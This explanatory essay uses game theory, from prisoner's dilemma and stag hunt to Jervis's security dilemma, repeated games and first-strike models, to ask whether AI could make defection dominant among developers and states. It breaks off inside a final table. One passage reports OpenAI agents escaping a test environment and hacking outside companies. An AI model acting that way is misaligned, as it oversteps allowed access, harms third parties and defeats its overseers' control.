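# Could AI make defection the dominant strategy in games between many parties?

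## What it means for defection to become dominant

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Much of it concerns cooperation that each party has some reason to break. A party *cooperates* when it acts in the way that would be best for the group if everyone did the same, and *defects* when it departs from that for its own advantage or safety. Defection is a *dominant strategy* when it leaves a party better off than cooperation would, whatever the others do, so a party may defect even if it trusts the others to cooperate.

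AI may increase what one actor can gain, or destroy, by acting alone. States, firms and individuals keep to many arrangements partly because they would not benefit from breaking them, and AI could change that. It might make defection dominant, or it might only make cooperation more fragile, or in some cases more stable. Telling these outcomes apart requires some game theory.

### Developers who say they would rather slow down

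In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They feared that AI systems could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and they wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday in September. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, the heads of the top labs were calling for limits again at the end of November, and Congress had still passed no new law.

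Take just two developers, A and B. Each can *pace*, which means holding development to the speed at which safety work advances, or *race*, which means going at full speed. Pacing is cooperation and racing is defection. Four payoffs are then possible for A:

- R, the reward, if both pace;
- T, the temptation, if A races while B paces;
- S, the sucker's payoff, if A paces while B races;
- P, the punishment, if both race.

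A payoff covers everything the player cares about, including safety, reputation and conscience as well as revenue. The numbers below are invented, and for most purposes only their order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pacing. Mutual racing is also the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

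This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that many regard it as the hardest of the two-player, two-choice cooperation problems. They add that better information or more talk would not help, because the players already know everything relevant. A conditional commitment would help. If A could bind itself to pace if and only if B paces, B would do best to pace.

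### Two gaps and five games

A's reasoning used two comparisons. The *temptation gap*, T − R, is the gain from defecting when the other player cooperates. The *fear gap*, P − S, is the gain from defecting when the other player defects. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a positive temptation gap "greed" and a positive fear gap "fear". Defection is dominant only when both gaps are positive, and changing the sign of either one produces a different game.

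| Game | T | R | P | S | T − R | P − S | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | Both defect |
| Cooperation dominant | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Both cooperate |

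(The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.)

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The hunters have no reason to leave for a hare unless they doubt that the others will stay. Cooperation can therefore hold without enforcement, but a rumour that creates such doubt can end it.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both defect by not swerving, both get their worst outcome. Similarly, if disaster were close to certain when two developers both raced, a developer whose rival would not slow down would do best to slow down itself. But each would then want to be the one known for never slowing down.

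Defection is dominant in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, but the players in a deadlock prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Two developers in a deadlock would therefore both refuse an enforceable agreement to pace development, which they would both sign in a prisoner's dilemma. A deadlock may still be bad for the rest of the world, because the payoffs count only what the players care about.

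Du and colleagues call a game a *social dilemma* if it has at least one positive gap and meets three conditions: R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition means that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken all qualify, but defection is dominant only in the prisoner's dilemma. So showing that AI development is a social dilemma does not show that defection is dominant in it.

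The usual description of the labs is loose in the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called their position the classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from a careers-advice charity, explains that nobody wants to slow down first because each week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Leo Gao of OpenAI made much the same point in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

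All of this supports R > P and P > S, but it isn't evidence about the temptation gap, which depends on what a developer would do if it knew that every rival had slowed down. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the developer would race anyway, but a stag hunt if it would prefer to slow down too, in which case the developers lack assurance that the others will slow down. On commercial payoffs alone, the temptation gap is probably positive, since a lone racer could take much of the market. But the signatories say that they also fear what racing would produce, and a developer that expected to suffer from it along with everyone else might not be tempted.

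Some developers have slowed down alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. Neither company would have had a reason to do this if racing at full speed were always the best choice, whatever the others did. But a short delay may set a developer back very little, and it may improve security, which the developer wants for its own sake. These cases therefore do not rule out a prisoner's dilemma over longer or deeper slowdowns.

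They do show how coarse a two-by-two table is. Du and colleagues point out that real dilemmas unfold over time, that players can cooperate by degrees, and that they can watch each other and react. (Repetition can sustain cooperation even where defection is dominant in each single round.)

Which game a developer is in also depends on what counts as cooperating. Amodei wants development to slow down, but Common Dreams quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from AI. A developer with his views could face a dilemma over slowing down and something close to a deadlock over stopping.

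The five games are a small sample. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct two-player, two-choice games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the players have at least some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of them. Here, "cooperative game" means a game in which cooperation is possible, or what they call "games permitting cooperation". Cooperative game theory is a different subject, a branch of mathematics that studies coalitions that can make binding agreements.

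### More than two players

In a game with N developers, C(k) is a developer's payoff from cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) is its payoff from defecting in the same situation. Defection is dominant if D(k) is greater than C(k) for every k from 0 to N − 1. With two developers, this means P > S (when k = 0) and T > R (when k = 1).

The economist Thomas Schelling plotted the payoffs from cooperating and defecting as two curves against the number of cooperators. Defection is dominant when its curve is higher at every point. Here is a small example with four developers, again with invented numbers.

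| Number of other developers who pace | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pacing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Payoff from racing, if racers profit from others' restraint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Payoff from racing, if they do not | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When racers profit from the restraint of others, racing pays more no matter how many others pace, so it is the dominant strategy. When they don't, racing pays more only if fewer than two others pace, and the game is a four-player stag hunt.

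Du and colleagues define the *minimum viable coalition* as the smallest number of cooperators at which each does better than it would if everyone defected. It is three in both versions of the example, since a developer that paces with two others gets 2, compared with 1 when all race. But members of such a coalition may still do better by leaving. In the version where racers benefit from others' restraint, any of the three can leave and get 3 instead of 2. In the other version, a member that leaves drops from 2 to 1, and the fourth developer would go from 1 to 3 by joining.

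Checking only the two ends of the table is not enough to show that defection is dominant, because defection can be the better choice at both ends but not in between. For example, a pact might take effect only once three of the four developers have joined. A developer might stay out if no more than one other had joined, and might also stay out if all three others had, since the pact would be safe without it. But if exactly two others had joined, its decision would determine whether the pact took effect, and joining may be the better choice.

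Schelling's model also assumes that only the *number* of cooperators matters. This assumption fits poorly when some developers are far ahead of others, because one leading developer that refuses to slow down may do more to undo a slowdown than several trailing ones.

### What "leverage" lumps together

People who worry that AI will undermine cooperation often say that it gives each actor more *leverage*, meaning that the actor can gain more for itself, or do more to others, by acting alone. The word covers three different things, which can have opposing effects on the incentive to defect.

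*Private gain* is the benefit that only the defector gets, such as the customers and researchers a company wins by racing. *External harm* is damage that a defection does only to others. *Shared harm* is damage to everyone, including the defector, as would happen if a developer lost control of a system dangerous enough to threaten its makers and everyone else.

A single event can harm both an AI developer and outsiders. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI also had to pause its own model training.

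If AI adds three points to the effect of each player's racing in the prisoner's dilemma above, the result depends on which payoffs those points change, which is why the distinction matters.

| What each racer adds | T | R | P | S | T − R | P − S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 points of private gain | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | +4 | +4 | Deadlock |
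| 3 points of external harm | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 | +1 | +1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 points of shared harm | 1 | 3 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −2 | Cooperation dominant |

More private gain widens both gaps, here by so much that the developers no longer want mutual restraint. More external harm makes mutual racing far worse but leaves both gaps unchanged, because B's racing now lowers A's payoff by three extra points whether A races or not. If racing also protected A from that harm, the fear gap would grow. More shared harm gives each developer a self-interested reason to hold back.

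That last result assumes that each additional racer makes the disaster worse. If one racer causes the full three-point loss for everybody and a second adds nothing, P is −2 while S stays at −3. The fear gap is then positive again and the game is a stag hunt, since a developer that expects the disaster anyway has little reason to pace alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build their systems. If he is right, one developer's care does lower the shared harm, though how much it does so when its rivals are careless is a separate question.

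If AI increases leverage, the result could therefore be a deadlock, an unchanged or worse dilemma, or a game in which cooperation is the dominant choice. The outcome depends on how much of the leverage is private gain, how much is external harm and how much is shared.

### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Theorists can work out which choices follow from a set of payoffs, but not what the payoffs are. Experimenters can set the payoffs and test whether people or language models choose as the theory predicts, but the stakes are nothing like those of a government or a large company. Real developers and governments face the right stakes, but observers have to infer their payoffs. When the labs ask for binding rules, this naturally suggests that they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, disagrees.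 Ya Libnan quotes him dismissing Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", rules that giants can afford but startups can't. On his reading, the labs want the rules for private gain, so their request isn't evidence of a dilemma.

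## How greater leverage changes the payoffs of a single encounter

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that would all prefer peace still arm against each other. To answer this, he varied the payoffs of a two-player game and examined how cooperation changed. He wrote about armies and navies, but the method works for any technology that changes what an actor can gain or destroy alone.

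### Jervis and the security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer also make other states less safe, a problem known as the *security dilemma*. Britain, for example, needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British saw Germany's fleet as a purely offensive weapon and often overlooked the danger their own fleet posed to German colonies and trade. Each side could feel threatened even if the other did not want a war.

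Jervis argued that four changes of payoff make cooperation more likely:

- a higher R, for instance because trade between the two states brings in more;
- a higher S, because a state can survive the other's cheating;
- a lower T, because a state has little use for what it could seize, such as territory that is expensive to garrison;
- a lower P, because an arms race or a war would cost both sides more.

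A higher R or a lower T narrows the temptation gap, and a higher S or a lower P narrows the fear gap. Cooperation is also more likely if each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate.

Narrowing a gap between payoffs may not be enough, though. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once, so changing their size matters only if it turns one game into another. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Raising S to 0.9 leaves defection dominant, while raising it to 1.1 turns the game into chicken. Jervis accepts that defection is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once. He applies his four changes to the stag hunt and to repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which he thinks work similarly.

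In a stag hunt, Oye's rule is too strong, because a player who is unsure of the other has to weigh the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperation is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

In the stag hunt with payoffs of T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player does better by cooperating if the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If S falls to −9, that threshold rises to about 91%. The game is still a stag hunt and both players still prefer mutual cooperation, but they need far more trust in each other to achieve it.

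This is roughly why Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited (a low S) drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go after the hare, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States are usually less vulnerable than the hunter because they are much harder to destroy than people. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation," which was his reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England.

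A state that can survive exploitation can also wait to see what the other side does before responding, so it doesn't have to defect out of fear that the other is about to. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, arguing that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Jervis also compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and might be in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs. These cases illustrate the argument well, but Jervis chose them for that purpose, and they don't measure how much S matters compared with the other three payoffs.

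In his view, the best situation is one in which a state would lose little if the other side cheated on an arms agreement but would lose a lot in the long run if agreements stopped working altogether. Being safe from cheating is not enough by itself. A state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else also loses little when cooperation fails, so the others have no way to pressure it and will probably arm.

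Making breakdown more damaging helps only up to a point. If mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes chicken, and each side can try to win concessions by threatening to cause a breakdown. De Gaulle won concessions when he threatened to break up the Common Market.

Jervis also reprints a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and he favoured building the railway. He didn't list the option of neither building, which Jervis thinks strongly biased the comparison. Much of the public discussion of AI races likewise leaves out the case in which everyone holds back.

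### A model with many actors

Jervis changes one payoff at a time, but a new technology will usually change several. A more destructive weapon, for example, lowers the payoff for being the only cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. The fear gap grows only if the only cooperator's payoff falls further. With a small model, we can track these changes for any number of actors. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from published work.

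There are n actors, and each gets 0 if nobody defects. Four quantities describe a defection:

- *b* is the private gain;
- *c* is the shared harm to each actor;
- *h* is the external harm to each of the others;
- *v* is the share of the external harm from *other* defectors that an actor wards off by defecting itself.

If m others defect, an actor that cooperates gets −m(c + h). An actor that defects gets b − c − m·c − m(1 − v)h. Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of defecting:

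**b − c + m·v·h**

Most of the damage that others do drops out, because an actor suffers it whatever it chooses. Only the part it could avoid by defecting remains. This is how the model includes the security dilemma, in which defecting protects the defector (v) and endangers everyone else (h).

Suppose n = 5, b = 2, c = 3, h = 1 and v = 0.5. The table gives the advantage of defecting in this case and in three others that each change one number.

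| Case | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | Stag hunt |
| External harm h rises to 4 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 | +7 | Stag hunt |
| Private gain b rises to 4 | +1 | +1.5 | +2 | +2.5 | +3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Shared harm c rises to 6 | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | Cooperation dominant |

In the starting case, an actor does better by cooperating if it expects fewer than two others to defect. If exactly two others defect, it gets −8 either way, and if three or four do, it does better by defecting.

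Defection becomes dominant once b is greater than c. An actor gains least from defecting when nobody else defects, and its gain is then b − c. Because this gain does not depend on h, no amount of external harm can make defection dominant by itself. Even if each defection could ruin every other actor, an actor that expected the others to cooperate would still lose a point by defecting.

Greater external harm means that fewer defectors are needed to make everyone else in the stag hunt defect. When c is greater than b, an actor is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when (c − b)/(v·h) others defect. That number is two in the starting case, where h is 1. It falls to one half when h is 4, so a single defector gives the rest reason to defect. (If h were below 0.5, cooperation would be dominant, because an actor would do better to cooperate even if all four others defected.) Greater harm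 also makes universal defection worse, with each of the five actors getting −21 when h is 4, compared with −15 when h is 1.

Raising the private gain b above 3 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It remains one until b reaches 17, above which the five actors would rather all defect than all cooperate. With h at 4, this upper limit is 23. External harm therefore widens the range of b in which all the actors would sign an enforceable agreement, but it gives them no more reason to keep an unenforceable one.

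More shared harm protects cooperation, which becomes dominant in the starting case once c is above 4. But this threshold rises as parties have more to fear from others. With h at 4, c would have to be above 10. Payoffs shift in similar ways in two published analyses of AI races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at a stag hunt after counting the risks that cooperation would reduce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a risk that builds up for unsafe developers turns a deadlock into a social dilemma.

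The formula also implies that greater leverage changes which choice is best only if some kinds of leverage grow faster than others. If AI made b, c and h all ten times as large, the advantage of defecting would also be ten times as large, but its sign would stay the same in every column. An actor would therefore need exactly as much trust in the others as before.

Actors usually don't know how many others will defect. If each of the others defects with probability q, an actor should expect (n − 1)q defectors, and it does best to cooperate as long as

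q < (c − b) / [(n − 1)·v·h].

The limit is 0.5 in the starting case and 0.125 when h is 4. If h stays at 1 but there are fifty actors, it is about 0.04, because the actor can still tolerate only two expected defectors but there are now 49 others who might defect. A technology that gives more actors a dangerous capability can therefore undermine cooperation even if it makes nobody more powerful than the existing actors. Oye adds that having more players also makes cooperation harder in practice, because it is harder to identify common interests, work out an agreement and predict what everyone else will do.

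### Which AI capabilities could move the numbers

Nobody can measure b, c, h and v in a real dispute, but we can often tell whether a capability would raise or lower them.

Better targeting would mostly lower c, which could make a more precise weapon worse for cooperation than a more powerful one. Suppose a state attacks a rival's banks with malicious software. If the software spreads indiscriminately, it may reach the attacker's own banks or damage a financial system that both states depend on. An AI system that kept the attack to its intended victims would remove much of this shared harm. If c fell from 3 to 1.5 in the model while b stayed at 2, defection would become dominant, even though the attack would be no more profitable and do no more external harm than before.

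If b is the defector's gain minus the retaliation or sanctions it expects, attacks that are harder to attribute would raise b. They would also make it harder for everyone else to tell how many defectors there are. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, gives the example of people who would rather carry a weapon if everyone else does, but not if everyone else is unarmed. If the weapons are hidden, nobody knows whether the others are armed. In the model, an actor that can't see what the others are doing has to guess at q, and with h at 4 it defects if its estimate of q is more than one in eight.

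Cheap AI labour could also raise b by cutting the cost of work that used to need a skilled team, such as planning a fraud or breaking into a network. It could increase n too, because people who could never have hired such a team could now do the same work.

Shared harm could grow if AI helped to make things that nobody can contain, such as a pathogen that infects people on both sides or an AI system that its developer can't control. That would discourage defection if the actors believed in the danger. But if a developer finds a way to control its own systems, c falls, which weakens one of the developer's reasons for not racing. The world may well be safer overall, but its safety then depends more on the method working and less on anyone's restraint.

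External harm would probably rise if one attack could hit thousands of victims running the same software, and fall if defenders used AI to find and fix the software's flaws first.

The effect on v depends on whether actors can protect themselves without defecting. If the only way to be safe from rivals' systems is to build equally powerful ones at full speed, v is high. If developers that keep to a slower pace can get the same protection, v is zero, and in the starting case an actor always scores one point less by defecting, however many others defect. Jervis similarly argued that when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe.

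### Where the model is too simple

All the actors in the model are equal, as they are in Schelling's curves. If instead b is greater than c for just one of the five actors, that actor will defect whatever the others do. When h is 1, the other four can keep cooperating, because each would lose half a point by defecting too. When h is 4, each would gain a point by defecting, so all five end up defecting.

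To an outside observer, this would look like a game in which defection was dominant for everyone, but it calls for a different remedy. Schelling separates situations that need coercion or an enforceable contract from those in which the better outcome holds by itself once people expect it. Here, one actor has to be coerced, and the other four need only be assured that the coercion has worked. A larger group is more likely to include an actor who has to be coerced. If each actor independently has a 2% chance of being that kind, the chance of at least one is about 10% among five actors and 64% among fifty.

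The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied an arms race between two players who don't know each other's payoffs. Each player almost certainly prefers that neither arms, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is also a small chance that arming is a player's dominant strategy. In their model, even an arbitrarily small chance of this can make an arms race certain, through a multiplier effect.

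The five-actor model can show how such a multiplier works. Suppose v stays at 0.5, but each actor's loss from defecting alone, c − b, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.2 and 3.8, and only the actor itself knows its value. For 5% of actors the loss is negative, so they defect whatever the others do. Actors with a very small loss then defect as well, because they fear meeting one of that 5%. This gives actors with slightly larger losses a reason to defect too, and so on. With h at 1, the share of defectors settles at 10%. With h at 4, the share rises from 5% to 15%, then 35%, then 75%, and then 100%.

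External harm can't make defection dominant for any actor, but it can lead every actor to defect, including the large majority who would much prefer that nobody did.

Under the same uncertainty, talk can help, although it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström find that if the chance of facing a player whose dominant strategy is to arm is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players talk first and an arms race almost never happens. The effect of fear also depends on the game. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009), they contrast the stag hunt, where aggression provokes more aggression, with chicken, which they treat as a model of pre-emption and deterrence.

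The model also simplifies by assuming that each defection does as much damage as the last. It can therefore never produce chicken, because other people's defections only add to the advantage of defecting. Chicken can arise if damage accelerates. Suppose two actors have b at 4, and the first defection does 3 points of shared harm but the second does 8. An actor then gains 1 point by defecting alone and loses 3.5 by defecting second.

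Harm may also come all at once, after some threshold. Such a disaster restrains an actor only to the extent that the actor's own choice affects whether it happens. For example, a disaster might take 15 points from each of the five actors once the number of defections reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Each further defection then has a one in five chance of triggering the disaster, so its expected shared harm is 3, the same as c in the starting case. With fifty actors and a threshold anywhere from one to fifty, the expected harm from one more defection is only 0.3. That is less than the private gain of 2, so defection is dominant even though the disaster is as bad as before.

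Experiments on climate cooperation suggest the same. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten had to contribute enough poker chips to avert a loss for everyone. When the players knew they needed 150 chips, 80% of groups succeeded, but none did when the number could be anything from 140 to 160.

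Hurlstone and colleagues ran their own version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put up to $4 a round into a common account for ten rounds. If the group fell short of a target, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the target was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. The wide uncertainty undermined cooperation. A warning halfway through helped, though not reliably, when it narrowed the range to within 10% of the target, but not when it narrowed it to within 30%. The sums were small and the players could make pledges to each other, so the percentages won't carry over to governments. But if people struggle to avert a disaster they know is coming because they can't tell how much restraint is enough, it may be even harder for AI developers, who also disagree about how likely the disaster is.

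Finally, the model has no third party to punish defectors. Adding one reduces the advantage of defecting by the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. When b is 4, defection is dominant without a penalty, but an expected penalty of more than 1 turns the game back into a stag hunt, and one of more than 3 makes cooperation dominant. If investigators can identify half of all defectors, a fine of just over 6 makes cooperation dominant, but if AI makes attacks so hard to trace that they can identify only one in ten, the fine has to be over 30. Penalties would also have to be raised if AI made every defection more powerful. If b, c and h were all ten times as large, the expected penalty would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

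## Retaliation, first strikes and detection

In a game played once, the victims of a defection have no chance to respond. States and companies usually deal with each other again, and the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even when defection is dominant in each round considered alone.

### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This *discount factor* lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if a player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for ever.

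A player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, the players can sustain cooperation if they value the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

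The threat is credible, because a player that expects permanent defection does best to defect as well. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect from the first round onwards. If the players choose between this rule of retaliation and always defecting, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so always defecting is no longer dominant. But the game has to be open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

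The same condition applies to the model with n actors. R is 0 and T is b − c, and T − P works out as (n − 1)[c + (1 − v)h], so cooperation can last if

δ ≥ (b − c) / {(n − 1)[c + (1 − v)h]}.

With five actors and b = 4, c = 3, h = 1 and v = 0.5, defection is dominant in a single round. An actor gains 1 point by defecting alone, and each gets −13 when all five defect, so the required discount factor is 1/14, or about 0.07. If h rises to 4, each gets −19 when all five defect, and the required discount factor falls to 1/20, or 0.05.

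In a single encounter, more external harm (h) could only hurt cooperation, but here it helps slightly because it makes the threatened punishment worse. Only harm that an actor can't ward off by defecting has this effect, so if defecting warded off all of it (v = 1), the requirement would be 1/12 however large h became. More private gain (b) makes cooperation harder to sustain, and raising b to 5 would double the requirement to 0.14.

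If these actors all defected for one round and then forgave, instead of punishing forever, the requirement would be 1/13, or about 0.08. This would also be safer, because under permanent punishment one accident or false alarm would end cooperation for good.

### What a first strike or a slow response changes

All of this assumes that the victims can hit back. Suppose instead that a defection is a first strike, and that the victims keep their ability to retaliate only with probability r. The striker gains T − R at once. In each later round it loses R − P if retaliation has survived, so its expected loss per round is r(R − P). Cooperation lasts if

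(T − R) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · r(R − P).

If the strike removes all retaliation with probability 0.95, then r is 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 per round. The requirement becomes 1/1.65, or about 0.61. If the probability is 0.99, the expected loss is 0.13 per round and the requirement rises to 1/1.13, or about 0.88.

Slow detection also weakens retaliation. A defector that nobody detects for L rounds collects T in each of them before the others respond, so the condition becomes

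δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a detection lag of ten rounds, δ has to be at least the tenth root of 1/14, which is about 0.77.

| Case | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Certain retaliation in the next round | 0.07 |
| The same, with external harm h at 4 | 0.05 |
| First strike removes retaliation with probability 0.95 | 0.61 |
| First strike removes retaliation with probability 0.99 | 0.88 |
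| Detection takes ten rounds | 0.77 |

A patient government might still meet all these requirements, but the first-strike figures assume that a successful striker gets a payoff of 0 in later rounds. This assumption favors cooperation, because a state that had disarmed its rivals could probably keep exploiting them. If success instead brought the striker g points in each later round, its expected payoff per round would be 0.95g − 0.65. Once g exceeds about 0.68, this is positive, and no amount of patience makes cooperation the better choice. With a 99% chance of success, the threshold for g is about 0.13.

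The model also assumes that a strike does no more immediate damage than any other defection, that all the victims respond together, and that the striker knows its chances. In practice, a government might attack because it wrongly believed that retaliation was impossible.

Failing to identify an attacker has the same effect in this model as being unable to retaliate. If victims can attribute only 5% of attacks, the requirement is again 0.61. It falls to 0.43 if they can attribute 10%, and to 0.13 if they can attribute half. Even modest progress in attribution could therefore help a lot where few attacks are now attributed. AI could help investigators, but it could also help attackers hide.

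### Second-strike forces

A *second-strike force* can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which no state could build one, and calls this case "safe first strike". He groups it with technologies that could devastate civilisation because they give powerful actors a reason to use them, rather than because they make destruction easier.

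Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces. Before then, Bostrom recounts, American war plans put much more emphasis on attacking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Submarines contributed most to stability because an attacker had almost no hope of destroying them all at once. Among the alternatives, keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental attack, and a large force of missiles in hardened silos could threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

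Bostrom then supposes that submarines are easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a wider area, and that missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first would destroy the other and would survive, or believe it would survive, relatively unscathed.

Bostrom says the main attraction of a nuclear first strike is that it removes the fear of suffering one. That is a fear gap, so two states that both preferred peace to a successful strike would be in a stag hunt, where striking is not dominant. He also considers a world in which a large nuclear attack brings great economic gains, perhaps because new manufacturing technology has made natural resources more valuable. Those gains add a temptation gap, and if it is positive for both states, striking becomes dominant in a single encounter.

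Fear alone could start a war, even without such gains. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of each other's fear could lead two rational players to attack. An armed homeowner and an armed burglar who meet at night might both prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because the other might be about to shoot for the same reason. Secure second-strike forces interrupt this reasoning, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack does not need to strike first.

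The possibility of a first strike can also reverse the usual advice about disarmament. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considered how many missiles would be left for retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles to survive, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, an attacker can reduce them to an expected 100 by firing 200. To get the same result, the attacker must fire 800 at an arsenal of 400 (two per target) and 2,400 at an arsenal of 800 (three per target). Two equal arsenals of 800 are therefore safer from a first strike than two of 200, though a war between them could be far worse.

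AI might threaten these forces by making them easier to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions submarines and mobile missile launchers as possible targets, but that does not show that a disarming strike would work. An attacker would have to find almost all of these forces at nearly the same time. If a state keeps four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, the attacker's chance of destroying all four is only 66%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all four, it would need a chance of almost 99% against each.

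That arithmetic assumes the four searches are independent, which is the assumption AI is most likely to invalidate. A new way of finding submarines in sensor data might work against the whole fleet or against none of it. The attacker would also have to trust a method it had never tested in war, but long before that, its rival might lose confidence in the fleet and put its other missiles on higher alert.

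### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that it depends partly on how much the two sides invest, whereas analysts often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. They also argue that attackers often benefit first and defenders later.

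One of their examples is the search for *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds x of them at random. Each flaw the attacker finds has a (10 − x)/10 chance of being unknown to the defender, so the attacker can expect x(10 − x)/10 zero days.

| Flaws found by each side | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
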